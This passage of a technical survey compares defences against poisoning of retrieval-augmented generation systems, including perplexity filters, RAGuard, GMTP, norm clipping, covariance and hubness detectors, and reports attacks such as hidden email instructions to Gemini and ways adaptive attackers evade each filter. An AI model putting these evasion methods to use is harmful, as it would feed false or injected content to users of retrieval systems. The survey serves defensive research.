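Scoring text in windows makes a perplexity filter more likely to wrongly flag clean text that contains unusual strings. A surname, web address or part number barely changes the average perplexity of a long passage but can dominate the average of a ten-token window, and a longer passage has more windows in which this can happen. In Jain and colleagues' test, the average share of ordinary instructions flagged rose from 6.3% with whole-text scoring to 8.9% with windows. The windowed filter flagged between 2.5% and 16% of them, depending on the scoring model.

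*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, tested perplexity filtering on emails that contained hidden instructions to the assistant. One attack added random tokens such as "cursor barr immense iodide" after readable instructions. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of these attacks on one version of Gemini and 69% on another. It caught none of the attacks from two other methods, which produced readable text throughout. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that an attacker can also lower perplexity by repeating text.

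### RAGuard: comparing two halves

RAGuard, a filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), splits each passage into two chunks. It does this because the part of a poisoned passage that gets it retrieved and the part that supplies the answer may differ sharply in fluency.

RAGuard runs when a query arrives. It retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual five, to bring in more clean ones, and calculates the log-perplexity f of each half. It then applies three tests:

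- **Perplexity difference:** f(first half) − f(second half). An unusually high or unusually low value counts as suspicious.
- **Perplexity maximum:** the larger of the two values. Only a high value counts.
- **Similarity to the query:** again, only a high value counts.

RAGuard sets its thresholds using 1,000 passages drawn at random from the collection, so that 2.5% of them fall beyond each limit. It removes any passage that fails at least one test and sends the best five that remain to the language model.

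If the ten improbable tokens in the 100-token example are all at the start, the halves have log-perplexities of 4.70 and 3.00, a difference of 1.70. If each half contains five of them, the difference is zero and the maximum is 3.85, the same as for the whole passage, so splitting does not help. A passage made entirely of gibberish also has a difference near zero, but its maximum is very high, which is why RAGuard needs both scores.

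The similarity test can't work exactly as the paper describes it. In a collection of 2.68 million passages, about 67,000 would be more similar to the query than 97.5% of a random sample. The retriever returns the 15 most similar passages, so the test would remove nearly all of them. The code presumably sets the threshold some other way.

Cheng and colleagues tested the filters against PoisonedRAG, with five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions and GPT-2 as the scoring model. The table gives the share of poisoned passages that each filter missed:

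| Filter | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 40.7% | 41.6% | 58.7% |
| Windowed perplexity | 29.2% | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| RAGuard's two perplexity tests only | 10.7% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| RAGuard with all three tests | 3.8% | 7.6% | 5.9% |

On Natural Questions with no attack, the whole-passage filter flagged 19.7% of clean passages, the windowed filter flagged 13.6%, and RAGuard flagged 4.3%. RAGuard's perplexity tests alone missed slightly more poisoned passages than the windowed filter did on two of the three question sets, so much of RAGuard's advantage in detection seems to come from its similarity test.

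Some of these numbers contradict one another. On MS MARCO, the perplexity tests alone caught 65.0% of the poisoned passages and the similarity test alone caught 20.2%. Together they could catch at most 85.2%, but the paper reports 92.4% for the full method. The false-positive rates also conflict. RAGuard removes any passage that fails any test, so adding a test can't reduce the number of passages it removes. Yet on Natural Questions under attack, the full version wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean passages, while a version without the perplexity-maximum test flagged 40%.

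The results for whole-passage perplexity also disagree with those of Kim and colleagues, whose filter missed less than 1% of PoisonedRAG passages, although both groups used GPT-2. The thresholds probably differed, and the amount of gibberish in each passage may have differed too. The gap is large enough to show that a single detection rate means little without these details.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the scoring model. On Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 3.8% of poisoned passages with GPT-2, 4.9% with a 560-million-parameter model and 6.6% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. These results don't support their conclusion that larger models work better, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 560-million-parameter one.

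### GMTP: checking the tokens that drive retrieval

Filters that compute perplexity over windows or halves of a passage search for gibberish with no information about where it is. Kim and colleagues' GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) uses the retriever to locate it, by checking the tokens that most increase the passage's similarity to the query.

For each retrieved passage, GMTP works as follows:

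1. Calculate the gradient of the similarity score with respect to each token's vector, much as HotFlip does. A large gradient means that the token has a strong influence on the score.
2. Keep up to ten tokens with the largest gradients, provided they are above the passage's average.
3. Hide each of these tokens in turn and have BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, estimate the probability of the original token. BERT uses the text on both sides of the gap, while GPT-2 uses only the text before it.
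4. Average the five lowest probabilities. This is the passage's P-score.
5. Remove the passage if its P-score is less than a tenth of the average for 1,000 clean pairs of queries and relevant passages.

On Natural Questions with the DPR encoder, the clean average was 0.225, so the threshold was about 0.02. In the PoisonedRAG test, the five probabilities averaged 0.0002 for poisoned passages and 0.18 for ordinary ones. Because this gap is so wide, the exact threshold matters much less than it does for ordinary perplexity.

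Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on 200 queries from each of three question sets, with two encoders and three attacks. Two of the attacks use HotFlip. The third, AdvDecoding, uses a language model to choose tokens that are similar to the query and natural to read.

| Attack | Removed by GPT-2 perplexity above 200 | Removed by GMTP |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (HotFlip) | 99.6–100% | 98.7–100% |
| Phantom (HotFlip) | 100% | 100% |
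| AdvDecoding | 2–87% | 96.7–100% |

These are shares of the poisoned passages that would otherwise have been in the top ten. GMTP wrongly flagged between 2.3% and 5.1% of clean passages. It also prevented most of the wrong answers. With DPR on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG changed the answer to the attacker's version for 80% of questions without a defence and 3.5% with GMTP.

GMTP does no better than the plain filter against the HotFlip attacks. It does better against AdvDecoding, but the evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look, because Kim and colleagues made only five AdvDecoding passages, all triggered by the word "iPhone", and counted each one every time it appeared in the results for the 200 queries.

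GMTP also harms ordinary search more than its false-positive rate suggests. Kim and colleagues measured ranking quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. With Contriever and no attack, GMTP lowered nDCG from 0.515 to 0.386 on MS MARCO and from 0.604 to 0.519 on HotpotQA. The plain perplexity filter lowered it by 0.01 or less on both. The passages GMTP wrongly removes must often be the relevant ones. A passage that answers a question about an obscure person or product tends to contain that rare name, which largely determines the similarity score but which BERT can't guess.

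GMTP averages the probabilities of five tokens, so it is weaker when the attacker changes only one. If one token has a probability near zero and the other four have probabilities of 0.2, the average is 0.16, well above the threshold. Kim and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG passages with a single optimized token, using DPR on Natural Questions. The retriever returned 282 of the 1,000 passages, compared with 678 when each had ten optimized tokens. GMTP removed half of the 282 but 99.9% of the 678, so about 140 passages with one optimized token got through, compared with about one passage with ten. An attacker who expects GMTP therefore does better by optimizing fewer tokens.

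An attacker could also skip optimization and use a fluent false passage that is relevant enough for the retriever to return. Kim and colleagues did not test this and expect GMTP to struggle with it. Ordinary perplexity is not a usable alternative, because *TriShieldRAG* (2026) found that it did worse than guessing at separating model-written poisoned passages from clean text.

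## Unusual norm or position in embedding space

Embedding filters use only a passage's vector. The retrieval system has to compute this vector anyway, so the filters add very little computation. They check either how long the vector is or where it lies relative to the vectors of clean text.

### Limiting the norm

A dot-product retriever can rank a passage whose embedding has a large norm above a more relevant passage. Suppose the query has norm 1. A benign passage with norm 1.5 and a cosine of 0.6 to the query scores 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90. A poisoned passage with norm 3.0 and a cosine of 0.35 scores 3.0 × 0.35 = 1.05, so it ranks higher.

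Zhong and colleagues proposed clipping, which shortens every embedding longer than a limit α to exactly α and keeps its direction:

E_clip = E × min(‖E‖, α) / ‖E‖

Their paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make long embeddings even longer. With α = 1.75, the legitimate passage still scores 0.90 because its norm is below the limit. The poisoned passage drops to 1.75 × 0.35 = 0.61 and ranks second.

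The clipping test used Contriever with Natural Questions and 50 poisoned passages. An attack counted as successful if at least one poisoned passage reached the top 20.

| Limit α | Attack success | Retrieval accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 | 0.0% | 49.8% |

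A limit close to zero gives every embedding the same norm, so the ranking is the same as under cosine similarity. This lowers accuracy by 6.9 points, so Contriever's norms carry some useful information about relevance. A limit of 1.75 lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. It isn't clear why the looser limit of 2.25 lowers it more than the 1.75 limit does, since *Reproducing HotFlip* puts the average norm of ordinary passages at 1.69.

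Clipping is better than a filter that deletes passages with long embeddings in one respect: it keeps clean passages above the limit in the collection, though they may rank lower.

The poisoned passages in this test were optimized without accounting for the limit. An attacker who expects clipping can optimize the clipped score instead. Once the norm reaches α, only a better direction raises that score, so the task becomes much like attacking a cosine encoder. Such attacks can work well. With ten passages per topic, Ben-Tov and Sharif reached the top ten for 27% to 79% of unseen queries on five cosine encoders, compared with 56% to 100% on four dot-product encoders.

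The norm signal disappears under cosine similarity because a vector's length doesn't affect its score, so the search doesn't favor long vectors. Even with the original vectors, before any scaling to norm 1, a defender would have no particular reason to expect longer ones from poisoned passages.

The signal is also unreliable on some dot-product encoders, such as Dragon+, where poisoned passages had nearly ordinary norms. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, made poisoned documents by appending text to a medical question. A norm filter detected these documents on Contriever, but in other tests the norms of clean and poisoned documents overlapped. They suggest that document length may explain the difference, because Contriever gives longer documents embeddings with larger norms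 and the biomedical encoder MedCPT does not. If so, a norm filter on Contriever partly measures document length.

Retrievers that store a vector for each token, such as ColBERT, have no single norm to check. They are harder to attack, but in Zhong and colleagues' test, 50 passages of 250 tokens each still reached the top 20 for 20.1% of Natural Questions queries.

### Attacks that keep the norm low

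Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that deletes every passage whose norm exceeds the largest clean norm, so it flags no clean text at all. It caught the passages from their standard GASLITE attack on Contriever-MS. They then added a penalty on length, so that the search maximized

m·E(a) − λ‖E(a)‖

where m is the average query embedding and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With ten passages per topic, this version reached the top ten for 9.6% of unseen queries after filtering, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks. Without a filter, standard GASLITE reached 99.9% on the same encoder.

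The filter therefore blocked most of the attack even when the attacker knew about it. The attack's success fell sharply once the penalty pushed norms below about 2, near the top of the range for clean passages. A similar penalty on perplexity worked much better for Ben-Tov and Sharif, preserving most of the attack on another encoder.

However, 9.6% is probably not the best an attacker can do. Since m·E(a) equals ‖m‖ × ‖E(a)‖ × cos θ, the penalized objective can be rewritten as

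‖E(a)‖ × (‖m‖ cos θ − λ)

If the bracket is positive, a longer embedding still scores higher, and if it is negative, a shorter one always does. The attacker wants a norm just below the filter's limit, but the penalty never favors one. A search that rejected candidates above the limit and otherwise maximized similarity would suit the attacker better. Ben-Tov and Sharif also expect that attackers can improve the trade-off between norm and success.

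### Distance from the centroid

The simplest test of position measures how far a text lies from the centroid, the average of all embeddings in the collection. With c as the centroid, the suspicion score of a text x is

1 − cos(E(x), c)

*Semantic Chameleon* tested this score, which it calls "semantic drift", on 96,561 Wikipedia articles and 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The attacks used pairs of documents on subjects such as bypassing a company's login system. Most of each document was ordinary prose, since the gradient-guided search could change at most 15% of its tokens.

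The paper compared four filters by their best F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned and recall R is the share of poisoned documents that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Filter | What it flags | Wikipedia | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Documents far from the average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 |
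| Keyword anomaly | Documents full of words that are rare in the collection | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Clustering | Documents that appear together in results unusually often | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Query pattern differential | Documents retrieved mostly for sensitive queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

These scores are low. If the centroid filter caught every poisoned document, an F1 of 0.182 would mean that 10% of the documents it flagged were poisoned, and 0.014 would mean 0.7%.

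The difference between the two collections suggests that the centroid filter mainly detected unusual subject matter. A document about login systems is unusual in an encyclopedia but typical of a security site. A benign Wikipedia article on the same subject would probably look about as suspicious as the attack.

The query pattern differential did best on both collections. It divides a document's appearances for sensitive queries by its total appearances, so the defender needs query logs and a list of sensitive queries. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it caught 66.7% of the poisoned documents on Wikipedia and 16.7% on the security site.

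*Semantic Chameleon* calls all these detection results exploratory, and the test set was evidently small, since its recall figures of 16.7%, 66.7% and 100% would all be possible with only six poisoned documents. The keyword results also conflict. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the keyword filter reportedly caught 66.7% of poisoned documents on the security site. That would mean about 68 false alarms and an F1 of at least 0.05, but the paper reports the filter's best F1 there as 0.010.

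A more basic problem with centroid distance is that passages aimed at many topics can lie closer to the centroid than clean text does. If half the clean embeddings in a collection are at (1, 0) and half are at (0, 1), the centroid is (0.5, 0.5). Every clean text then has a cosine of 0.71 to the centroid, which gives it a suspicion score of 0.29. A poisoned passage aimed equally at both topics points in the same direction as the centroid and scores 0, so the filter ranks it as the least suspicious text in the collection. Real queries and passages are not distributed this neatly, but the best place for a hub is near the middle of the queries, which may well be near the middle of the corpus too.

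### Directions in which clean text hardly varies

Euclidean distance from the average embedding weights all directions equally, but clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.0 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Text A differs from the average by 2.0 in the first direction, and text B differs by 0.5 in the second. By Euclidean distance, A is more unusual. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation in its direction and squaring the result gives 4 for A and 25 for B, so B is much more unusual by this measure.

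DRS (directional relative shift) is a detector that looks for shifts in the directions where clean text hardly varies. Kumar and Sahaym trace it to *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks for RAG*, an unpublished conference submission from 2025.

Xian and colleagues tested a closely related method. The defender first collects an anchor set, made up of clean documents relevant to the queries that need protection. The score of a new document with embedding x is

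s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average anchor embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the anchor embeddings vary in each direction. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure in statistics. The filter flags a document that scores above 95% of the anchor set.

Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and an anchor set may be too small to estimate the variance in all of them reliably. Xian and colleagues therefore move every variance part of the way toward the average variance. This stabilizes the calculation but weakens the test in low-variance dimensions, where it is most sensitive. In the example above, moving the variances 10% of the way to their average changes them from 1.0 and 0.01 to about 0.95 and 0.06, and texts A and B then both score 4.2.

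In this study, each poisoned document consisted of a question followed by whatever text the attacker wanted to insert, such as false medical advice or someone's personal details. Across 225 combinations of encoder, collection, question set and inserted text, the poisoned document ranked in the top two for 58% to 100% of questions. The covariance filter detected these documents almost perfectly in nearly all cases and caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG passages.

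Xian and colleagues explain both the attack's success and the filter's by what happens when text follows a question. If the added text has little to do with the question, the embedding moves from E(q) to roughly E(q) + v, where v is at right angles to E(q). The dot product with the query is then

E(q)·(E(q) + v) ≈ E(q)·E(q)

which is as high as if the document contained only the question. Honest documents come nowhere near this. On Contriever, the five best clean documents were at an angle of about 70° to the query on average, and their dot products with it were only 15% to 28% of the query's dot product with itself. The poisoned documents therefore lie well away from the clean documents that answer the same questions, although they are very close to the questions.

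This result depends on the defender knowing which queries need protection and already having trustworthy documents for them, which is realistic for a fixed set of medical questions but not for an open-ended assistant. A legitimate FAQ page that repeats a question before answering it might also look much like the attack. At the intended false alarm rate of 5%, scanning the two million PubMed abstracts in one of the collections would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. The true rate could easily be higher because the threshold comes from the same documents that determine μ and Σ.

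An adaptive attacker could also estimate the covariance from public documents and add the score to the search as a penalty, much as Ben-Tov and Sharif did with the norm.

### Why a poisoned passage can be an inlier

To be retrieved for one question, a passage has to be close to that question in embedding space, and so are the relevant benign passages. Suppose the ten best benign passages have cosines of 0.60 to 0.75 to the query. A poisoned passage with a cosine just above 0.60 would enter the top ten. At 0.70 it would be well within the range of the benign results, and a filter that removed it based on its distance from the query would also remove some of them.

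Optimized passages often exceed this range. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to attack 50 known queries one at a time, and its passage ranked first for every query on all nine encoders. On MiniLM, the passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to their query, compared with 0.62 for passages that just included the query's text. A filter that compares new memory entries with past queries can flag such extreme closeness. But the attacker doesn't need to get this close and can stop the search as soon as the passage ranks high enough.

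The problem is worse when several poisoned passages support the same false answer. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, describe such passages as a "dense inlier". The passages must resemble the query to be retrieved, and they resemble one another because they make the same claim. Unpoisoned passages about different aspects of the question may be more scattered, so a filter that looks for isolated texts is more likely to flag one of them than a poisoned one.

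Li and colleagues' experiment supports this. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a language model wrote three passages arguing for the same wrong answer, and the retriever returned five passages. A filter that looked for outliers in relevance removed all the retrieved poison in only 8% of attacks, and one that looked for isolated passages did so in 17%. Their own method, CoordGuard, did so in 73%, but it looks for tight groups of passages instead, so it can't detect a lone poisoned passage.

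Another experiment compared ways of choosing which passages to delete while keeping the number of deletions the same. With no defence, the model gave the attacker's answer to 58% of the questions for which it received at least one poisoned passage. Deleting passages at random lowered this to about 48%, but deleting those furthest from the query left it at 57%, presumably because this mostly removed unpoisoned passages.

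*BiRD* (2026) shows the same pattern in a two-dimensional t-SNE projection of Contriever embeddings for questions from HotpotQA, where the poisoned documents form dense clusters and the benign ones are widely scattered. t-SNE can distort distances and densities, so the plot alone is weak evidence. *GuardRAG* (2026) measured the distances directly and found that poisoned documents were closer to one another than to benign ones for 896 of 900 queries.

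A passage aimed at one question can still be an outlier in some other direction, as Xian and colleagues' documents were. But retrieval requires only closeness to the query, so an attacker who knows the filter is free to imitate legitimate passages in every other respect.

### Embeddings crowded into a narrow cone

Attacks on many questions at once depend heavily on how embeddings are distributed. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity close to zero, typically between about -0.04 and 0.04 in 768 dimensions. Many encoders instead produce embeddings that lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity.

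A simple model shows why aligning a passage with the direction that all embeddings share helps the attacker. Suppose each embedding combines this shared direction with a part specific to the text's subject, so that two unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of ρ. A passage that points exactly along the shared direction then has a cosine similarity of √ρ to every query. A relevant honest passage has a cosine similarity of ρ + 0.4 × (1 − ρ) to the query if their subject-specific parts have a cosine similarity of 0.4.

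| Cosine of unrelated texts, ρ | Passage at the centre of the cone | Relevant honest passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

A single passage at the centre of the narrow cone outranks a relevant answer to any question, while one at the centre of the wide cone falls far short of this. The passage in the narrow cone would have a centroid distance of zero, compared with 0.16 for ordinary texts there, so a filter would have to flag unusually small distances to catch it.

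Ben-Tov and Sharif found that anisotropic encoders tended to be easier to attack. Their results for five cosine encoders include the average cosine between search queries and unrelated toxic statements, a rough measure of how crowded each space is. The last two columns below show how often GASLITE reached the top ten for unseen queries on a topic.

| Encoder | Cosine of query and unrelated statement | One passage | Ten passages |
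|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 43% | 70% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 17% | 45% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 51% | 79% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 12% | 38% |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 5% | 27% |

Four of the encoders follow the expected order, but Arctic was the easiest to attack despite a fairly low cosine. Ben-Tov and Sharif's own measure of anisotropy uses random pairs of texts, so it may rank the encoders differently. They present the link as a correlation and leave the question of cause to later work. With so few encoders, other differences between them could explain much of the correlation.

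Anisotropy also means that a distance threshold chosen for one encoder cannot be reused on another. An unrelated statement has a cosine similarity of 0.69 to the query on E5, but on MiniLM that is higher than the average for passages that contain the query word for word.

An operator worried about broad attacks could choose an encoder that spreads its embeddings more evenly. This need not reduce search quality much, since aMPNet scored 39.7 on the 100-point measure of ranking quality and E5 scored 41.8. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that developers could also encourage an even spread during training. Neither step would do much to protect a single question the attacker knows in advance, because the passage then has to be close to only one point.

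## Unusually frequent retrieval

A filter can also count how often the retriever returns each item, whatever the item's wording or position. For a set of queries Q, the count is

Nₖ(x) = the number of queries in Q that have x among their top k results

Every query retrieves exactly k items, so the average count across n items is always k × |Q| / n. The filter looks for items with counts far above this average. Its main difficulty is that some ordinary items also have counts that high.

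### Why hubs occur naturally

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is 5 in any number of dimensions, but the counts become much more uneven as dimensions are added. Their skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few points have very high counts, was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Across 50 real data sets, skewness also tended to rise with dimension, but less strongly (correlation 0.62).

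Some items are retrieved unusually often because they are closer to the mean of the collection. An item's average squared distance to the others equals its squared distance from the mean plus a constant. If items have 100 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the constant is 100. A typical item also has a squared distance of 100 from the mean, so its average squared distance to the others is 200. For an item with a squared distance of 70 from the mean, the average is 170.

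Being slightly nearer the mean hardly matters in three dimensions, because most items have close neighbours. In 100 dimensions, no item has close neighbours and all distances are similar. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that a point slightly nearer the mean then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it is still far from all of them.

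Radovanović and colleagues found one exception, cosine distance on normally distributed points. Such points surround the origin evenly, so no direction is more central than another. Embeddings crowded into a narrow cone have a central direction, so text retrieval doesn't benefit much from this exception.

The centre is nearly empty in real collections, which leaves room for an attacker's vectors. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted vectors there, equal in number to about 1% of the collection. The inserted vectors appeared in roughly 30% of top-ten results, or roughly 80% when placed at the centres of separate clusters instead.

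### A hub made on purpose

A single item can do far more damage when the attacker optimizes it. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) attacked image search, where the query is a text caption and one encoder places captions and images in the same space. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then slightly adjusted the pixels of an ordinary image over 1,000 steps to bring its embedding closer to that average.

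The collection had 5,000 images and 25,000 test captions, so an image ranked first for five captions on average. The unmodified image that ranked first most often did so for 102 captions, while the optimized image ranked first for 21,136. Using more than 100 captions to optimize the image brought little further gain.

The hub succeeded partly because image search gives captions low similarity to their own images. That cosine similarity averaged only 0.311, while the hub's similarity to all captions averaged 0.392, so the hub outranked most of the correct images. When the queries were also images, a hub ranked first for only 5.5% of them, though it reached the top ten for 87.7% in a small collection of 200.

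Text collections are harder to dominate. Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed a single passage at the full range of MS MARCO queries, and it reached the top ten for almost none of them. With 100 passages, they reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of queries on most encoders. Contriever is again the exception, since one passage can reach the top ten for most queries.

### How Cisco's detector works

Cisco's open-source Adversarial Hubness Detector scans an existing store for such items. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe the procedure:

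1. Choose probe queries. The tests used 10,000 per scan, half of them embeddings of random stored items and half the centroids of clusters of items. The scanner can also use real queries if the operator has them.
2. Retrieve the top 20 items for each probe and record a weighted hit for each item. Hits with a high rank or high similarity count for more.
3. Convert each item's weighted hit rate into a z-score, using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD).
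4. Group the probes into clusters and measure how evenly each item's hits are spread across them.
5. Add random noise to the probes and check whether the 200 leading candidates keep their hits.
6. Add the parts together. By default the z-score has a weight of 1, the spread 0.3 and the stability under noise 0.2.

Using a sample of probes is a reasonable shortcut. *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues) gives theoretical guarantees for a method of this kind.

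An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but an extreme hub inflates both. Suppose seven items have 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 96 hits. The mean is 17 and the standard deviation 32.3, so the last item has a z-score of only 2.4. With seven items, no ordinary z-score can exceed 2.45, however extreme the outlier.

The robust version is

z = (count − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

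The median here is 4. The distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 92, and their median, the MAD, is 1. Dividing each distance by 1.4826 times the MAD gives a score of 62 for the last item and 1.3 for the item with six hits. The factor 1.4826 makes the score match an ordinary z-score when the data follow a normal distribution.

The formula needs enough probes for the size of the store. If each probe returns 20 results, 10,000 probes produce 200,000 hits. That is an average of 40 hits per item in a store of 5,000, but in a store of a million, at least 800,000 items have no hits. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the formula divides by zero. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) uses a similar score and avoids this problem by setting a minimum for the denominator.

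The spread across clusters is a normalized entropy. With p₁ to pₘ as the shares of an item's hits that come from each of m clusters, it is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log m

With four clusters, an item whose hits are split evenly scores 1.0, and an item with 97% of its hits in one cluster and 1% in each of the others scores 0.12. In the tests, hubs aimed at all queries scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06, so this part of the score helps only against broad attacks.

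The stability check relies on a hub near the centre keeping its hits when the probes move slightly. The default noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate, which for a 512-number embedding adds a vector about 0.23 long to a probe of length 1. One test used 0.15, which makes the noise more than three times as long as the probe. The hit counts of optimized hubs still changed by less than 4%, while those of hubs made by averaging document embeddings changed by up to 68%. The scanner adds points for stability, so a fragile hub should get a lower score from this check, although Habler and colleagues present the difference as a way to catch fragile hubs.

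### What the tests found

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. An operator reviewing the ten highest-scoring items (0.2% of the collection) would have found nine hubs. Reviewing 20 items (0.4%) would have found all ten, along with ten clean items. In a collection of financial texts, five planted hubs were the five highest-scoring items.

Habler and colleagues also scanned a million MS MARCO passages without planting anything. The 99th percentile score was 2.3 and the 99.9th was 5.0, and the passages an operator would have reviewed all scored below 10. The planted hubs had scored 13 to 17, so they suggest investigating anything above 10.

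This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the planted and clean scores come from different collections. The average item had 40 hits in the collections used for the planted scores, but only 0.2 in the one used for the clean scores. A hub planted among the million passages would have competed with far more items and might have scored quite differently.

The hubs were also optimized directly as vectors, with no check that any image or text has such an embedding. This setup fits an attacker who publishes a data set with precomputed embeddings, one of the routes that Li, Zhou and colleagues describe, but not an attacker who can only post text. Pathak and Sharma did use HotFlip to turn hubs into 32-token passages. Their count-based filter caught an average of 91% of these passages over five runs, with a range of 79% to 100%. The same filter had caught every vector hub aimed at all queries.

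The attack in the Cisco tests used no knowledge of the detector, and Habler and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who knew about the detector could split the target queries among more passages, which would lower each passage's retrieval count. Planting many hubs also distorts the baseline. Across five collections, the z-score's average AUROC was 1.00 when planted items made up at most 2% of the collection, but 0.82 when they made up 30%.

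A high count doesn't indicate intent either. In Cisco's announcement of the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning each flagged document for malicious content.

### Items aimed at one topic

Suppose 100 of 10,000 probes are about tax law, and a poisoned passage reaches the top 20 for all 100. A natural hub with 300 hits spread evenly over every subject has three times as many hits as the poisoned passage. If the scan uses only the tax probes, the poisoned passage still has 100 hits, while the natural hub has about three.

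Habler and colleagues tested this with ten topic hubs and 15 benign general hubs. In a global scan, the benign hubs filled all ten review places, so recall fell to 0%. When the scan used only queries from the target topic, recall was 100%.

The topic hubs still ranked near the top globally, with an AUROC of 0.995. If this collection had about 5,000 items, like the others, each topic hub ranked below about 25 clean items on average. An operator who reviewed the top 35 items instead of the top ten would probably have found most of the hubs.

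Topic scans can require many reviews because the operator doesn't know which topic to check. One of Cisco's image collections has 101 categories, so reviewing the top ten items in each would mean up to 1,010 reviews in a collection of 5,010 items.

Pathak and Sharma, by contrast, found no reliable benefit from using separate counts per topic instead of one count over all queries. They tested five encoders on two collections of 100,000 documents. The table shows their results as they increased the penalty on a topic hub for appearing outside its topic.

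| Target-topic queries reached | All saved queries reached | Hubs caught by the global count |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 7% | 0.0% | 35.5% |

Hubs that evaded detection by the global retrieval count had mostly stopped working against queries on their own topic. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to the narrow cone that the embeddings occupy. The average query on each topic points in nearly the same direction as the average of all queries, so a passage can't easily get close to one without getting close to the other.

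The two results differ largely because the filters may flag different numbers of clean items. Cisco's test allowed ten reviews. Pathak and Sharma set their threshold to flag 1% of clean documents, or about 1,000 in a collection of 100,000. At that setting, a document is flagged if it would rank in the top ten for about four of 5,571 saved queries. Even a modest topic hub meets that threshold.

The one exception they found was a set of COVID-19 research papers with only 50 queries, where a working topic hub could evade both kinds of count. The topic count did worse there because ordinary papers on the subject also appear in the results for a large share of its few queries.

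Zhang and colleagues' topic hubs also varied in visibility. Hubs aimed at a cluster of similar captions ranked first for all of their targets, but also for 8.6% of other captions (over 2,000), far more than any natural hub. Hubs aimed at captions containing a chosen word ranked first for only 28.6% of their targets and about 0.2% of captions overall (around 50), about half as many as the strongest natural hub.

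A related defence, querybank normalization, keeps every item in the store but lowers the similarity scores of items that are close to many saved queries. It reduced the share of captions for which the general hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero. The cluster hubs still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets, and the word hubs for 22.9%.

### Items aimed at one question

A passage written for one question needs to appear in only one result list, and many ordinary passages appear in several, so a filter that counts appearances can miss it. In their later paper, Pathak and Sharma tested the most extreme case, a document whose embedding is identical to the target query's. This document ranks first for that query, but their count-based filter would have admitted it for 50.6% of 10,200 target queries. On a collection of general web text, the figure was 89.9%.

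The filter stopped the rest because many saved queries resembled the target. An attacker can usually get around this by moving the embedding slightly away from the average query. After the median shift needed, the embedding still had a cosine similarity of 0.986 to the target.

### Scoring an item before storage

To close the gap between periodic scans, Pathak and Sharma's filter estimates the count before an item enters the store. For each saved query, the system keeps the similarity score of the current tenth result. A new item would enter that query's top ten if it scored higher, so the filter only has to compare two lists of numbers:

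| Saved query | Current tenth-place score | New item's score | Enters the top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | No |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.50 | No |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.62 | No |

The item's score is 2/5, or 40%, and the filter holds it for review if this exceeds the threshold. With 5,571 saved queries, scoring an item and updating the stored values took 0.9 milliseconds, while computing the embedding took 26 milliseconds.

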